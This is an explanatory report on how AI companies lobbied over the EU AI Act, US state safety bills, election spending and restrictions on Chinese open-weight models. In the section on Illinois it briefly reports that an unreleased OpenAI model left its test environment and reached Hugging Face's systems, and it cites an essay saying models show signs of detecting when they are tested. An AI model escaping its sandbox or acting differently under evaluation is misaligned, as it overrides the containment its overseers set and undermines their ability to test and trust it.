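1. If the developer provides no safety at all, the adapter would choose to add only 0.25, which is illegal.
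2. To reach 0.40 alone, the adapter must spend 0.16. Its share of the revenue is 0.20, so it still makes a profit of 0.04 and stays in business.
3. The developer also receives 0.20 and spends nothing. That is more than the 0.1875 it earned before, so it prefers to do no safety work.
4. Final safety drops from 0.50 to 0.40.

With this equal split, the rule backfires when the minimum is between 0.375 and 0.50. Below 0.375, the developer continues its safety work as before, because stopping would lose it more revenue than it would save. A minimum above 0.50 raises safety, but adapters do badly if it applies only to them. The table compares these results.

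| Rule | Final safety | Developer's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Adapter must reach 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Adapter must reach 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| Developer must reach 0.50, adapter 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The developer does best when a strict rule applies only to the adapter, because the developer then provides just enough safety to keep the adapter in business and keeps all the profit. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to argue that the law should regulate uses.

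In the last row, both companies earn more than they would without regulation. Each would like the other to invest more in safety but cannot trust it to do so, and the law makes the commitment binding. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies openly ask for regulation. Critics of Altman's proposal seldom considered that a company might profit from such a rule without harming a competitor.

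Laufer and colleagues prove that for any division of revenue that gives each company a share, some weak rule on adapters will backfire. They also find the effect in simulations where companies invest in performance as well as safety. But the result depends on developers doing some safety work before the law exists. If customers will not pay for safety, developers may do none, so there would be no safety work for a weak rule on adapters to reduce. The analysis also assumes only one developer. With several, an adapter could switch to a safer model, which would limit how far any developer could cut back on safety.

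The model shows that exempting developers is not always the cautious choice, even when the rules for adapters look sensible. But nobody has measured the relevant costs and revenues at real companies, so the model does not show that the French, German and Italian proposal would have made AI less safe.

### The Code of Practice

The AI Act took effect in August 2024, but much of it sets goals for companies without specifying how to meet them. For example, a developer of a model with systemic risk must "assess and mitigate" that risk, but the Act does not list which tests to run. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies these details. A company that signs and follows the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, while others must show compliance in some other way.

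The Commission's AI Office invited nearly 1,000 participants to help prepare the Code, and independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, and its German partner LobbyControl accused the AI Office of giving large developers privileged access. Developers had their own workshops with the lead experts, while civil society groups had fewer chances to take part. The two organisations argued that this weakened the Code. The third draft had moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the risks that every signatory must assess to a list of risks to consider.

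Officials can partly defend the unequal access by pointing to the Act, which lets the AI Office invite developers to help draw up the Code and gives civil society, academics and other companies a supporting role. Developers also know best which tests are feasible. But because legislators wrote the unequal access into the law, the AI Office could follow its rules and still hear too much from developers.

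Some developers thought the final Code, published in July 2025, was too strict. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Google signed but warned that parts of the Code could slow the development of AI in Europe or expose trade secrets. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral and Aleph Alpha were also among the 26 companies on the Commission's first list of signatories that August. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright.

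The signatures do not show that the Code favours incumbents. Its safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, so most small developers avoid its most expensive requirements. Companies that already ran similar tests on their models could adopt the chapter more cheaply than a new competitor. But Meta, which could easily have afforded it, was the most prominent company to refuse. In its 2026 statement on the Act, OpenAI promised to keep strengthening its compliance and described giving European cyber agencies access to its most advanced cyber models.

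### Who writes the standards

Harmonised standards serve a similar purpose for high-risk systems. The Commission asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write them, and they gave the job to their joint committee, JTC 21. Once the Commission has accepted a standard and published its reference in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. A company may use another method, but then it has to prove that the method is good enough.

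A standard can therefore make a legal duty strict or easy. The Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias. A standard might require them to compare error rates between men and women and correct any large gap, or only to write down how they looked for bias. The second would be cheaper for every company but protect job applicants less.

In a January 2025 report, *Bias baked in*, Corporate Europe Observatory found that 55% of the 143 members of JTC 21 worked for companies or consultancies, while 9% came from civil society. Almost a quarter of the corporate representatives came from American companies. Corporate Europe Observatory argued that the Commission had handed decisions about fundamental rights to a private body in which large technology companies had too much influence, and that the companies preferred vague standards to strict ones.

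A count of members does not show who won the arguments, because consultants may work for clients with different interests and national standards bodies, not individual committee members, decide the final vote. A 2022 EU regulation gave these bodies alone the power to make decisions on standards the Commission requests, which makes it hard to pack a meeting as the American steel companies did in Boston. The Commission must then check that each standard satisfies the law. Groups representing consumers and workers can take part in the drafting but cannot vote on the result.

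These safeguards work better against a rule that openly favors some companies than against a weak one. A national body can more easily see that a draft excludes a competitor's product than that a test for bias misses most of the bias. The experts best placed to notice the weak test may work for companies that would have to pay for a better one.

### The deadlines

The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025, more than a year before most duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026. JTC 21 missed that date. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral's Mensch, asked the EU to pause the main duties for two years. A Commission spokesman answered that there would be "no stop the clock", no grace period and no pause. A week later Mistral said it would sign the Code of Practice.

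In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay after all, arguing that companies could not reasonably comply without the standards. Negotiators for Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement in May 2026 to move the duties for uses such as recruitment and education to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products such as machinery to August 2028. CEN and CENELEC had meanwhile shortened their procedures, aiming to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026.

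The delay gave companies most of what they had asked for on high-risk systems, but it does not show that their representatives had slowed JTC 21 down. The committee had to write standards for a new technology and a new kind of law, and get many countries to agree on them, which takes time. But the delay did give companies on the committee an incentive to hold up standards, because a late standard had become a reason to postpone the law. Consultancies and smaller suppliers that had prepared for the original date lost some of the value of that work.

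The developers of general-purpose models did not get the same relief. Their duties began in August 2025, though models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers in August 2026. The EU is therefore enforcing the duties on developers, which OpenAI, Mistral and three governments had tried to limit, before most of the duties on companies that adapt their models for high-risk uses.

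## AI companies and American state safety bills, 2024–2026

The European Union imposed duties on AI developers through a single law. The United States has no federal equivalent, so many of the same companies have argued over bills with similar duties in one state after another, starting with California, where several of them have their headquarters. Critics say these bills protect large developers from smaller competitors. Supporters say large developers invoke start-ups to avoid duties of their own.

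### SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most powerful models to test whether the models could help someone make a biological weapon or attack public infrastructure, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Developers would also have had to give their safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to switch off any model they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). If such a model caused harm, the attorney general could have held the developer liable.

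SB 1047 applied to a model only if its training used 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and cost at least $100 million. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports that the bill also covered a modified version if the changes cost $10 million or more.

Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI. Meta objected to "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. The start-up investor Y Combinator circulated a letter in which more than 130 start-up founders warned that vague language could "kill California tech".

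OpenAI (2024) also opposed the bill, fifteen months after Altman had asked the Senate to introduce licensing. It argued that biological and nuclear risks were matters of national security, that federal agencies had the expertise to handle them, and that states would compete with those agencies for scarce specialists. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported Wiener's reply that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". He was nearly right, because OpenAI did not call any of the bill's duties unworkable, although it objected to state officials enforcing them.

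Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He did not argue that it would crush small companies, and a law based on his reasoning would probably have covered more of them.

### Who the threshold would have caught

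The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which had investments in nearly 100 AI companies, argued that the $100 million threshold would not protect start-ups. It wrote that even young companies routinely spent more than that on training, and that several of its own start-ups had raised well over $100 million. But the threshold applied to the cost of training one model, and start-ups also have to spend investors' money on staff, failed experiments and other models.

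The firm also warned that the law would cover more companies as the technology advanced. It counted at least three models trained with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, from Google, Meta and OpenAI, and expected the number to triple within a year. The bill set 3 × 10²⁵ operations as its threshold for fine-tuning, or training an existing model further. To be covered for adapting someone else's model, a start-up would have had to use as much computing power as only the world's largest developers had used to build their own.

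Computing power for training was growing about fourfold a year, so the successor to a model trained with a tenth of the 10²⁶-operation limit would exceed the limit in about 20 months. The cost condition would have slowed the resulting expansion of the bill's coverage. If computing became so cheap that a small company could afford 10²⁶ operations, its model would probably cost less than $100 million and stay exempt. The firm's argument about discretion was stronger, since the bill allowed state officials to change the definition of a covered model from 2027.

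The bill could still have hurt companies below the threshold indirectly. Many start-ups build on open-weight models that larger companies give away, and Meta argued that developers would stop releasing these models if the law made them responsible for everything users did with them. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) supported the bill's goals but feared it would harm the open-source community. The shutdown duty eventually covered only models under the developer's direct control, which partly met this objection. Ion Stoica, a co-founder of the AI company Databricks, predicted that if the bill passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year. Chinese developers took the lead in open models even though Newsom vetoed the bill.

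### Anthropic's two letters

Accounts of Anthropic's position on SB 1047 contradict one another. Lansing (2026) writes in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* that the company publicly opposed the bill. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, writes that Anthropic first opposed it and then gave it hedged support.

On 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of an Assembly committee that it did "not support SB 1047 in its current form" but would support it if the legislature made all the amendments the company proposed. Its letter was marked "support if amended", whereas OpenAI's was marked "oppose". The legislature adopted many of the amendments but rejected many others. Anthropic never plainly endorsed the bill, but on 21 August it told Newsom that the new version's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", adding, "However, we are not certain of this" (Anthropic,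 2024).

Anthropic's proposed amendments would have made the law cheaper to obey. They would have removed the planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and extended the deadline for reporting safety incidents from 72 hours to 15 days. The state could have sued before any harm occurred only if a company had failed to publish or follow a safety plan, had lied about it, or had created an imminent risk of catastrophe. After a catastrophe, a court would have considered the quality of the plan in deciding whether the company was liable.

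Anthropic argued that a state agency could easily require the wrong things because nobody yet knew the best safety practices. Its own policy was less than a year old, and applying it to a product for the first time had exposed many ambiguities. The argument was reasonable and also served the company's interests, but it doesn't fit the theory that Anthropic wanted an expensive law to keep out newcomers. The company also proposed the $10 million minimum for fine-tuned models, which protected small firms that adapt other companies' models.

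### SB 53

Newsom appointed a group of experts after the veto, and Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on their June 2025 report. Newsom signed it that September. It mainly requires disclosure. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called it "very light-touch" and described two levels of duties:

- Every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a short report with each new model, covering matters such as its release date, languages and intended uses. It must also report serious safety incidents to the state.
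- A developer that also has more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It must summarise its assessments when it releases a model.

Neither level applies to most start-ups. A well-funded newcomer that trains a very large model before it has much revenue is subject only to the first. A company that already publishes the required information in its usual technical documentation does not have to write a separate report.

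The cost also looks modest for a company just over the revenue threshold. If it hired ten specialists at $400,000 each to write the plan and carry out the assessments, it would spend $4 million a year, or 0.8% of its revenue. These staffing figures are hypothetical, and a company that had never tested its models would need more people. The maximum civil penalty, $1 million, is 0.2% of that revenue.

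These low costs partly reflect lobbying. To meet opponents' concerns, legislators dropped the independent audits that would have been required from 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed whistleblower protections for contractors. These changes helped the largest companies. Legislators also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, which helped smaller ones.

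Anthropic endorsed SB 53. Meta called it a step in the right direction, while Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs, Collin McCune, said it would disadvantage start-ups. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. The committee noted, however, that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest changes.

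In a letter to Newsom that August, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked California on OpenAI's behalf to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal testing centre. PYMNTS quotes him pointing out that OpenAI had just announced it would sign the Code. The proposal would have spared companies duplicate work, but it would also have let them replace a duty under state law with a voluntary agreement. SB 53 lets state officials recognise federal rules that meet certain conditions.

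### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, in June 2025. The bill required safety plans and incident reports from companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, and it barred them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark worried publicly that the bill was too broad and might endanger smaller companies. Gounardes answered that he had written it to exclude smaller companies.

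Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53. The revised version uses the $500 million revenue threshold, drops the ban on risky releases and sets lower fines. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed it and called for a federal law. As in California, the companies more readily accepted a duty to publish their plans than a rule that could stop a release.

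### Sacks's charge against Anthropic

On 13 October 2025, two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, Clark published the essay *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*. He compared people facing AI to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, except that when the light comes on, the creatures are real. He wrote that he expected great benefits from AI but was deeply afraid, partly because models were beginning to show signs of detecting when they were being tested. He urged the public to make AI companies share more data about their systems' effects and failures.

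David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, replied the next day on X. He accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and said it was principally responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging start-ups. Clark called the attack perplexing. A week later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company preferred a single federal standard and had supported SB 53 because Congress had not acted. He noted that the law exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and said it would make no sense for Anthropic to harm start-ups because they were among its most important customers.

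The thresholds support Amodei's claim about start-ups. The history of the bills also counts against Sacks's claim about who was responsible. Anthropic declined to support Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, as written, and three advocacy groups, not Anthropic, formally sponsored SB 53.

Anthropic could still gain an advantage over its large competitors. Wiener's office said in a California State Senate press release that SB 53 turned the leading developers' voluntary safety commitments into law to create "a level playing field". As with the EU's Code of Practice, companies already doing what the law required would spend the least to comply. In its August 2024 letter, Anthropic had complained that some developers still had no safety policy and that others were vague about theirs. But OpenAI, Google and Meta had made commitments similar to Anthropic's, which limits the advantage it could expect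 over them.

Anthropic warned investors in October 2026 that the rules it advocated could "slow our growth relative to competitors". Lansing quotes the warning from the document the company filed before selling shares to the public. A company can face legal claims if it misleads investors in such a filing, so the warning is stronger evidence than a press statement. However, companies list every risk they can think of in these documents, and the warning does not show that Anthropic expected to lose overall from the rules. Lansing argues that supporting safety laws also makes the company look trustworthy to a suspicious public, much as Philip Morris hoped that supporting tobacco regulation would improve its image.

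### The charge against OpenAI, Meta and the investors

The AI Now Institute argues that AI companies spent 2023 calling themselves "pro-regulation" and then fought even a narrow bill like SB 1047 by presenting safety rules as a threat to innovation. On this account, companies use warnings about lost jobs and Chinese competition to frighten officials into choosing policies that suit them, just as they use warnings about dangerous AI.

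OpenAI wrote in 2024 that California's SB 1047 would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state. A year later, OpenAI (2025) warned of a "patchwork" of state rules and asked readers to imagine the Space Race under state-by-state regulation. Both times it asked for a national standard instead. Congress had not passed one, so OpenAI's position would have left developers with few binding duties for the time being. Andreessen Horowitz said SB 1047 would hurt start-ups, although the models it could point to belonged to large companies.

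The companies' best reply is that conflicting state laws waste effort and that federal officials know more about weapons and cyberattacks. A company can support a federal law and oppose a state one without being hypocritical. AI Now's description of SB 1047 as "baseline documentation and review requirements" also understates the bill, which included liability and required developers to be able to shut models down. In response to predictions that SB 1047 would drive companies out of California, Wiener said opponents had forecast the same about the state's 2018 privacy law and had been wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic also stayed in San Francisco after SB 53 took effect in January 2026, but SB 53 is too mild to show what SB 1047 would have done.

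### Illinois and OpenAI's change of position

OpenAI and Anthropic backed rival bills in Illinois in the spring of 2026. SB 3444, which OpenAI supported, would exempt a frontier developer from liability for a disaster that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused more than $1 billion in damage. The exemption would apply only if the developer had published a safety plan and had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that it would apply even if a model had helped someone make a nuclear or biological weapon.

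The threshold in SB 53 spares small companies a burden, but a threshold in a bill like this one, which reserves a legal shield for frontier developers, would protect the largest companies and leave smaller ones exposed to ordinary lawsuits. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked on stricter liability bills, told Munis that the approach was "pretty indefensible" because companies would get near-total protection in return for a very weak requirement. OpenAI said the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology, and pointed to its work with legislators in California and New York on laws with penalties.

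Anthropic called SB 3444 a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and supported SB 3261. SB 3261 would require developers to publish safety and child-protection plans and would make them liable if a model caused a child severe emotional distress, injury or death. Its incident-reporting rules would apply to risks that could kill or seriously injure 50 people. Anthropic's position would leave both Anthropic and OpenAI open to lawsuits, so it is harder to explain as an attack on a rival. However, a company that thinks its models are safer may expect to lose fewer cases.

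In July OpenAI disclosed that one of its unreleased models had left its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goryachev writes that on 22 August OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter by requiring monitoring of frontier models during training and testing, and stronger cybersecurity throughout development. In September it also endorsed four other California bills, including one on independent risk assessments and one on standards for AI auditors (Nair 2026).

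OpenAI now faced the accusation that Sacks had made against Anthropic. One critic told Fortune (2026) that the extra staff and monitoring technology would burden "smaller upstarts" and could become a regulatory "moat" around established companies. A year earlier, OpenAI itself had warned Newsom against putting large companies' duties on small ones. If the new duties applied to every frontier developer, a newcomer would have to pay for continuous monitoring before it had sold anything, but limiting them to companies above the $500 million revenue line would remove most of this objection. OpenAI's own model had already demonstrated the danger, however, and this had done some harm to the company's reputation.

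### Election money

The dispute also moved into elections. In August 2025, investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The network's donors include OpenAI president Greg Brockman, Andreessen Horowitz and Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that the network favours light regulation and had raised more than $100 million by June 2026.

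A rival network, Public First, started a few months later and supports stricter rules. Amodei gave it $1 million. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money not go to elections. Such a condition has limited effect if the gift pays for other work and frees other donors' money for campaigns.

Sledge analysed federal election filings and found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores, a congressional candidate in Manhattan. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, reports $19 million spent for Bores and $8 million against him. This total is probably higher because it includes other groups that favour AI safety. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that AI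 companies and a few wealthy individuals, on both sides of the regulation dispute, gave over $180 million to political groups before the November elections.

Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June to Micah Lasher, another member of the state Assembly. Lasher led by 39% to 35% with 85% of the vote counted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). Leading the Future had spent money to defeat Bores, but it is unclear whether its spending caused his loss. Lasher was the retiring congressman's chosen successor and the expected winner, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg put $10 million behind him. Bloomberg's and Leading the Future's money totaled $18 million on Lasher's side, almost the same as the $19 million that outside groups spent for Bores.

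The voters also did not clearly reject AI regulation. Lasher promised to pursue much the same AI agenda as Bores and said he would not take his cues from either company. In a survey that Rogelberg cites, AI ranked 29th among 39 issues in importance to voters.

The spending may have been aimed at other politicians more than at Manhattan's voters. Before the vote, Bores warned that the spending would deter lawmakers elsewhere from regulating AI, Newsday (2026) reported. Adam Kovacevich, whose trade group Chamber of Progress had opposed SB 53, likewise told Rogelberg that super PACs spend partly to send a signal to other politicians. Showing that the signal worked would require evidence from beyond this one primary that legislators dropped or weakened bills for fear of becoming the next target. California's legislature still sent Newsom several more AI bills that September. After the vote, Bores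 said that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

Leading the Future became more cautious after the primaries. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million on the general election, although its network had reported $34 million in cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Only 5% of direct spending by the AI super PACs went to contested general-election races. The network's general-election money went mostly to safe seats, where it could do little to change the result but might win goodwill in the next Congress. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centres and AI.

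## Warnings about Chinese and open-weight models, 2025–2026

State safety laws mostly bind American developers. In 2025 and 2026, American companies also warned the US government about Chinese competitors, several of which publish open-weight models that anyone can download, run and modify.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, sees both benefits and risks in open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, or weights. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that a company can run such a model without sending data to the developer, and that the developer cannot later change or discontinue it. But a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban abusers, repair a weak safeguard or withdraw the model, which the developer of a closed model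 keeps. Users can also often undo the training that makes an open-weight model refuse harmful requests.

Open-weight models threaten companies that sell closed ones, because anyone with enough computers can offer an open model for little more than the cost of running it. UK AISI used advertised prices to compare the cost of tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. In one pair, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, cost $0.28. In another, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task, while GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, cost $6.12.

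A ban on Chinese models would benefit sellers of closed models. It would not raise their own costs, so in Salop and Scheffman's terms any price increase would be profit, paid by their customers. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) cites an Andreessen Horowitz estimate that about 80% of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones.

### OpenAI's submission on DeepSeek

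In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that rivalled some of the best American models. Two months later, in response to a White House request for ideas for an AI Action Plan, OpenAI wrote that R1 was at best on par with several American models, but warned of significant risk in building critical infrastructure on DeepSeek's models, as with equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. It argued that the Chinese Communist Party could force DeepSeek to manipulate its models to cause harm, and that Chinese law required the company to hand over user data.

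TechRadar's *OpenAI calls on US government to ban DeepSeek* quotes OpenAI's proposal that "Tier 1" countries, a category in President Biden's chip-export rules, ban Chinese-made equipment and Chinese models that breached users' privacy and posed security risks, including the theft of intellectual property. Wiggers (2025), in *OpenAI calls DeepSeek ‘state-controlled,’ calls for bans on ‘PRC-produced’ models*, found it unclear whether OpenAI meant the ban on models to cover DeepSeek's online service, its downloadable models or both.

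The privacy argument supports limiting the service, which receives users' data, but not a model that an American company runs on its own servers. Intellectual property theft would mainly harm OpenAI, not the model's users. The Internet Governance Project (2025), a research group, accused OpenAI of presenting protectionism as a defence of democracy.

OpenAI's worry about infrastructure was more reasonable. A government may sensibly keep a rival state's suppliers out of its power grid even if no one has found a fault in their products. OpenAI also later released its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, so it was not trying to eliminate open models in general.

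### Anthropic and Nvidia on chips

Anthropic focused more on the chips that Chinese developers need to train their models. In April 2025 it urged the US government to tighten export controls, and claimed that smugglers had hidden chips in fake pregnancy bumps and among live lobsters. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, called these "tall tales" and said American companies should concentrate on innovation. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that export controls would lead Chinese customers to buy Chinese chips and help China build an industry outside American influence.

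Each company's position matched its business interests. Anthropic sells no chips and bars Chinese companies from using its Claude models, so the controls would raise its competitors' costs but not its own. Nvidia stood to lose customers, and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* refers to more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China. In the Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic’s ‘destroy the world’ doomerism backfired on America* (2026), the activist Jon Decker accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture scheme", noting that its competitors relied on Nvidia's chips.

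Later evidence supports Anthropic's claim that chips matter. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), people familiar with the Chinese developer Moonshot AI said the company expected the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or longer if it lost access to computing power abroad. Huang's argument concerns what Chinese companies will build once they have had years to replace American chips, so this evidence does not refute it.

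### The distillation accusations

A developer can also save computing power through distillation, in which it sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which helps explain why Anthropic found them hard to spot. TechInformed reported that none of the three companies had publicly responded by the time it published its article. The same month, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

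Anthropic objected to the fake accounts and to breaches of its terms of service, but it accepted that distillation was a legitimate method. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that critics called Anthropic an awkward messenger because it had settled a lawsuit over pirated books for $1.5 billion. The settlement doesn't make the accusation false, but outsiders could not check Anthropic's evidence, which came from its own account records.

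In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three American companies had begun sharing information about suspected distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit they had founded with Microsoft in 2023. Sharing signs of fraud can help each company protect itself. If they also agreed on which customers to refuse, they would face the antitrust questions that the steel-conduit makers faced in the Allied Tube case.

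By November there was more outside evidence of distillation. Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) carried a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. Reuters found that Chinese organisations were using increasingly sophisticated methods to train models on the outputs of American ones. The Business Times reported that better defences against distillation had helped delay GLM-5.5, the next large model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Its source was anonymous, but a delay for that reason would mean Z.ai had been relying on American models.

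### The open letter of July 2026

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The model came close to the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. On 20 July Axios reported that American officials had repeatedly considered restricting Chinese models. PPC Land summarises the plans in that report:

- The Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese developers on its Entity List, which would have effectively cut off American access to their models without a licence.
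- The White House had considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.
- The National Security Agency and a White House cyber office had considered publishing a warning about Chinese developers.

Other officials had stopped all these plans for fear of stifling innovation, but Kimi K3 had strengthened the case for restrictions. One anonymous source told Axios that every three to five months, leading AI companies or their allies brought the administration a proposal to ban open-source models. This is the most direct evidence that closed-model companies wanted a ban, but PPC Land's account does not name the companies.

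On 24 July Nvidia's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urged the government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". The first version had 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Andreessen Horowitz, and the list grew to 77 organisations. Google and OpenAI joined that weekend. The signatories conceded that nobody can recall released weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they argued that people defending computer systems need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. They defended distillation as a common technique, while accepting targeted laws and contracts against unlawful copying.

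Many signatories had a commercial reason to support the letter. Zhou (2026) explains in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that Nvidia profits when more companies run AI models on its hardware, whoever made the models. Nvidia had also invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, an American open-weight developer that signed the letter. OpenAI and Google, whose main products are closed, gave up little by signing because the letter did not commit them to publishing any weights.

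David Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in 2025, claimed on X that the top closed-model companies were hoping officials would "eliminate their open-source competition". Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that both companies had been warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that advances in Chinese models "are not an argument against openness" and called for a national framework to evaluate new models quickly. After OpenAI signed the letter, Anthropic was the only leading American developer that had not, and the accusation was aimed mainly at Anthropic.

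### Amodei's denial

In a post published by Anthropic on 27 July, Dario Amodei wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He conceded that a ban on Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal.

He also argued that a ban would not work. His greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI and use it for military superiority or repression. China's army could use such a model whether or not American companies did, and its developer might never publish it. Another fear was that open models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, but he argued that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

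Instead, he asked the government to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, stop industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He agreed with the letter's signatories that open models increase competition and customers' control. But he doubted that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he wrote, an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years.

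### What the companies had asked for

Anthropic's published requests support Amodei's denial. They concern chips, distillation and testing, and none is for a ban on open-weight models. Decker claimed that Anthropic wanted to lock Americans out of Chinese AI products, but his article cites no document in which the company asked for that.

Critics had a better argument about the effects of Anthropic's requests. Bokhari (2026) wrote in *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry's Black Sheep* that mandatory testing and a crackdown on distillation could significantly restrict open models without banning them. For example, a closed and an open model might both be able to help plan a cyberattack. If regulators judged each model together with its safeguards, the closed one might pass while the open one failed, because users could run the open one without filters or monitoring.

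Amodei did not explain in the post what would happen to a model that failed the tests. He said less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities, should be exempt, and he cited research by Anthropic and AE Studio that might make open models safer. The tests would also apply to Anthropic. In Massachusetts, the company had endorsed a bill requiring independent tests every six months, while OpenAI backed a version without that requirement. The British law firm Mishcon de Reya considered Anthropic's worries about cyberattacks credible, but thought restrictions might favour large AI companies and would not stop sophisticated attackers.

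Anthropic's request on distillation would help its business more directly, because the government would protect the company's models from low-cost imitators. Anthropic's leaders also did not always sound neutral about openness. A week before Amodei's post, Clark (2026) contrasted the "controllable frontier" of closed models with the "lawless openly diffused frontier" in *Import AI 465*.

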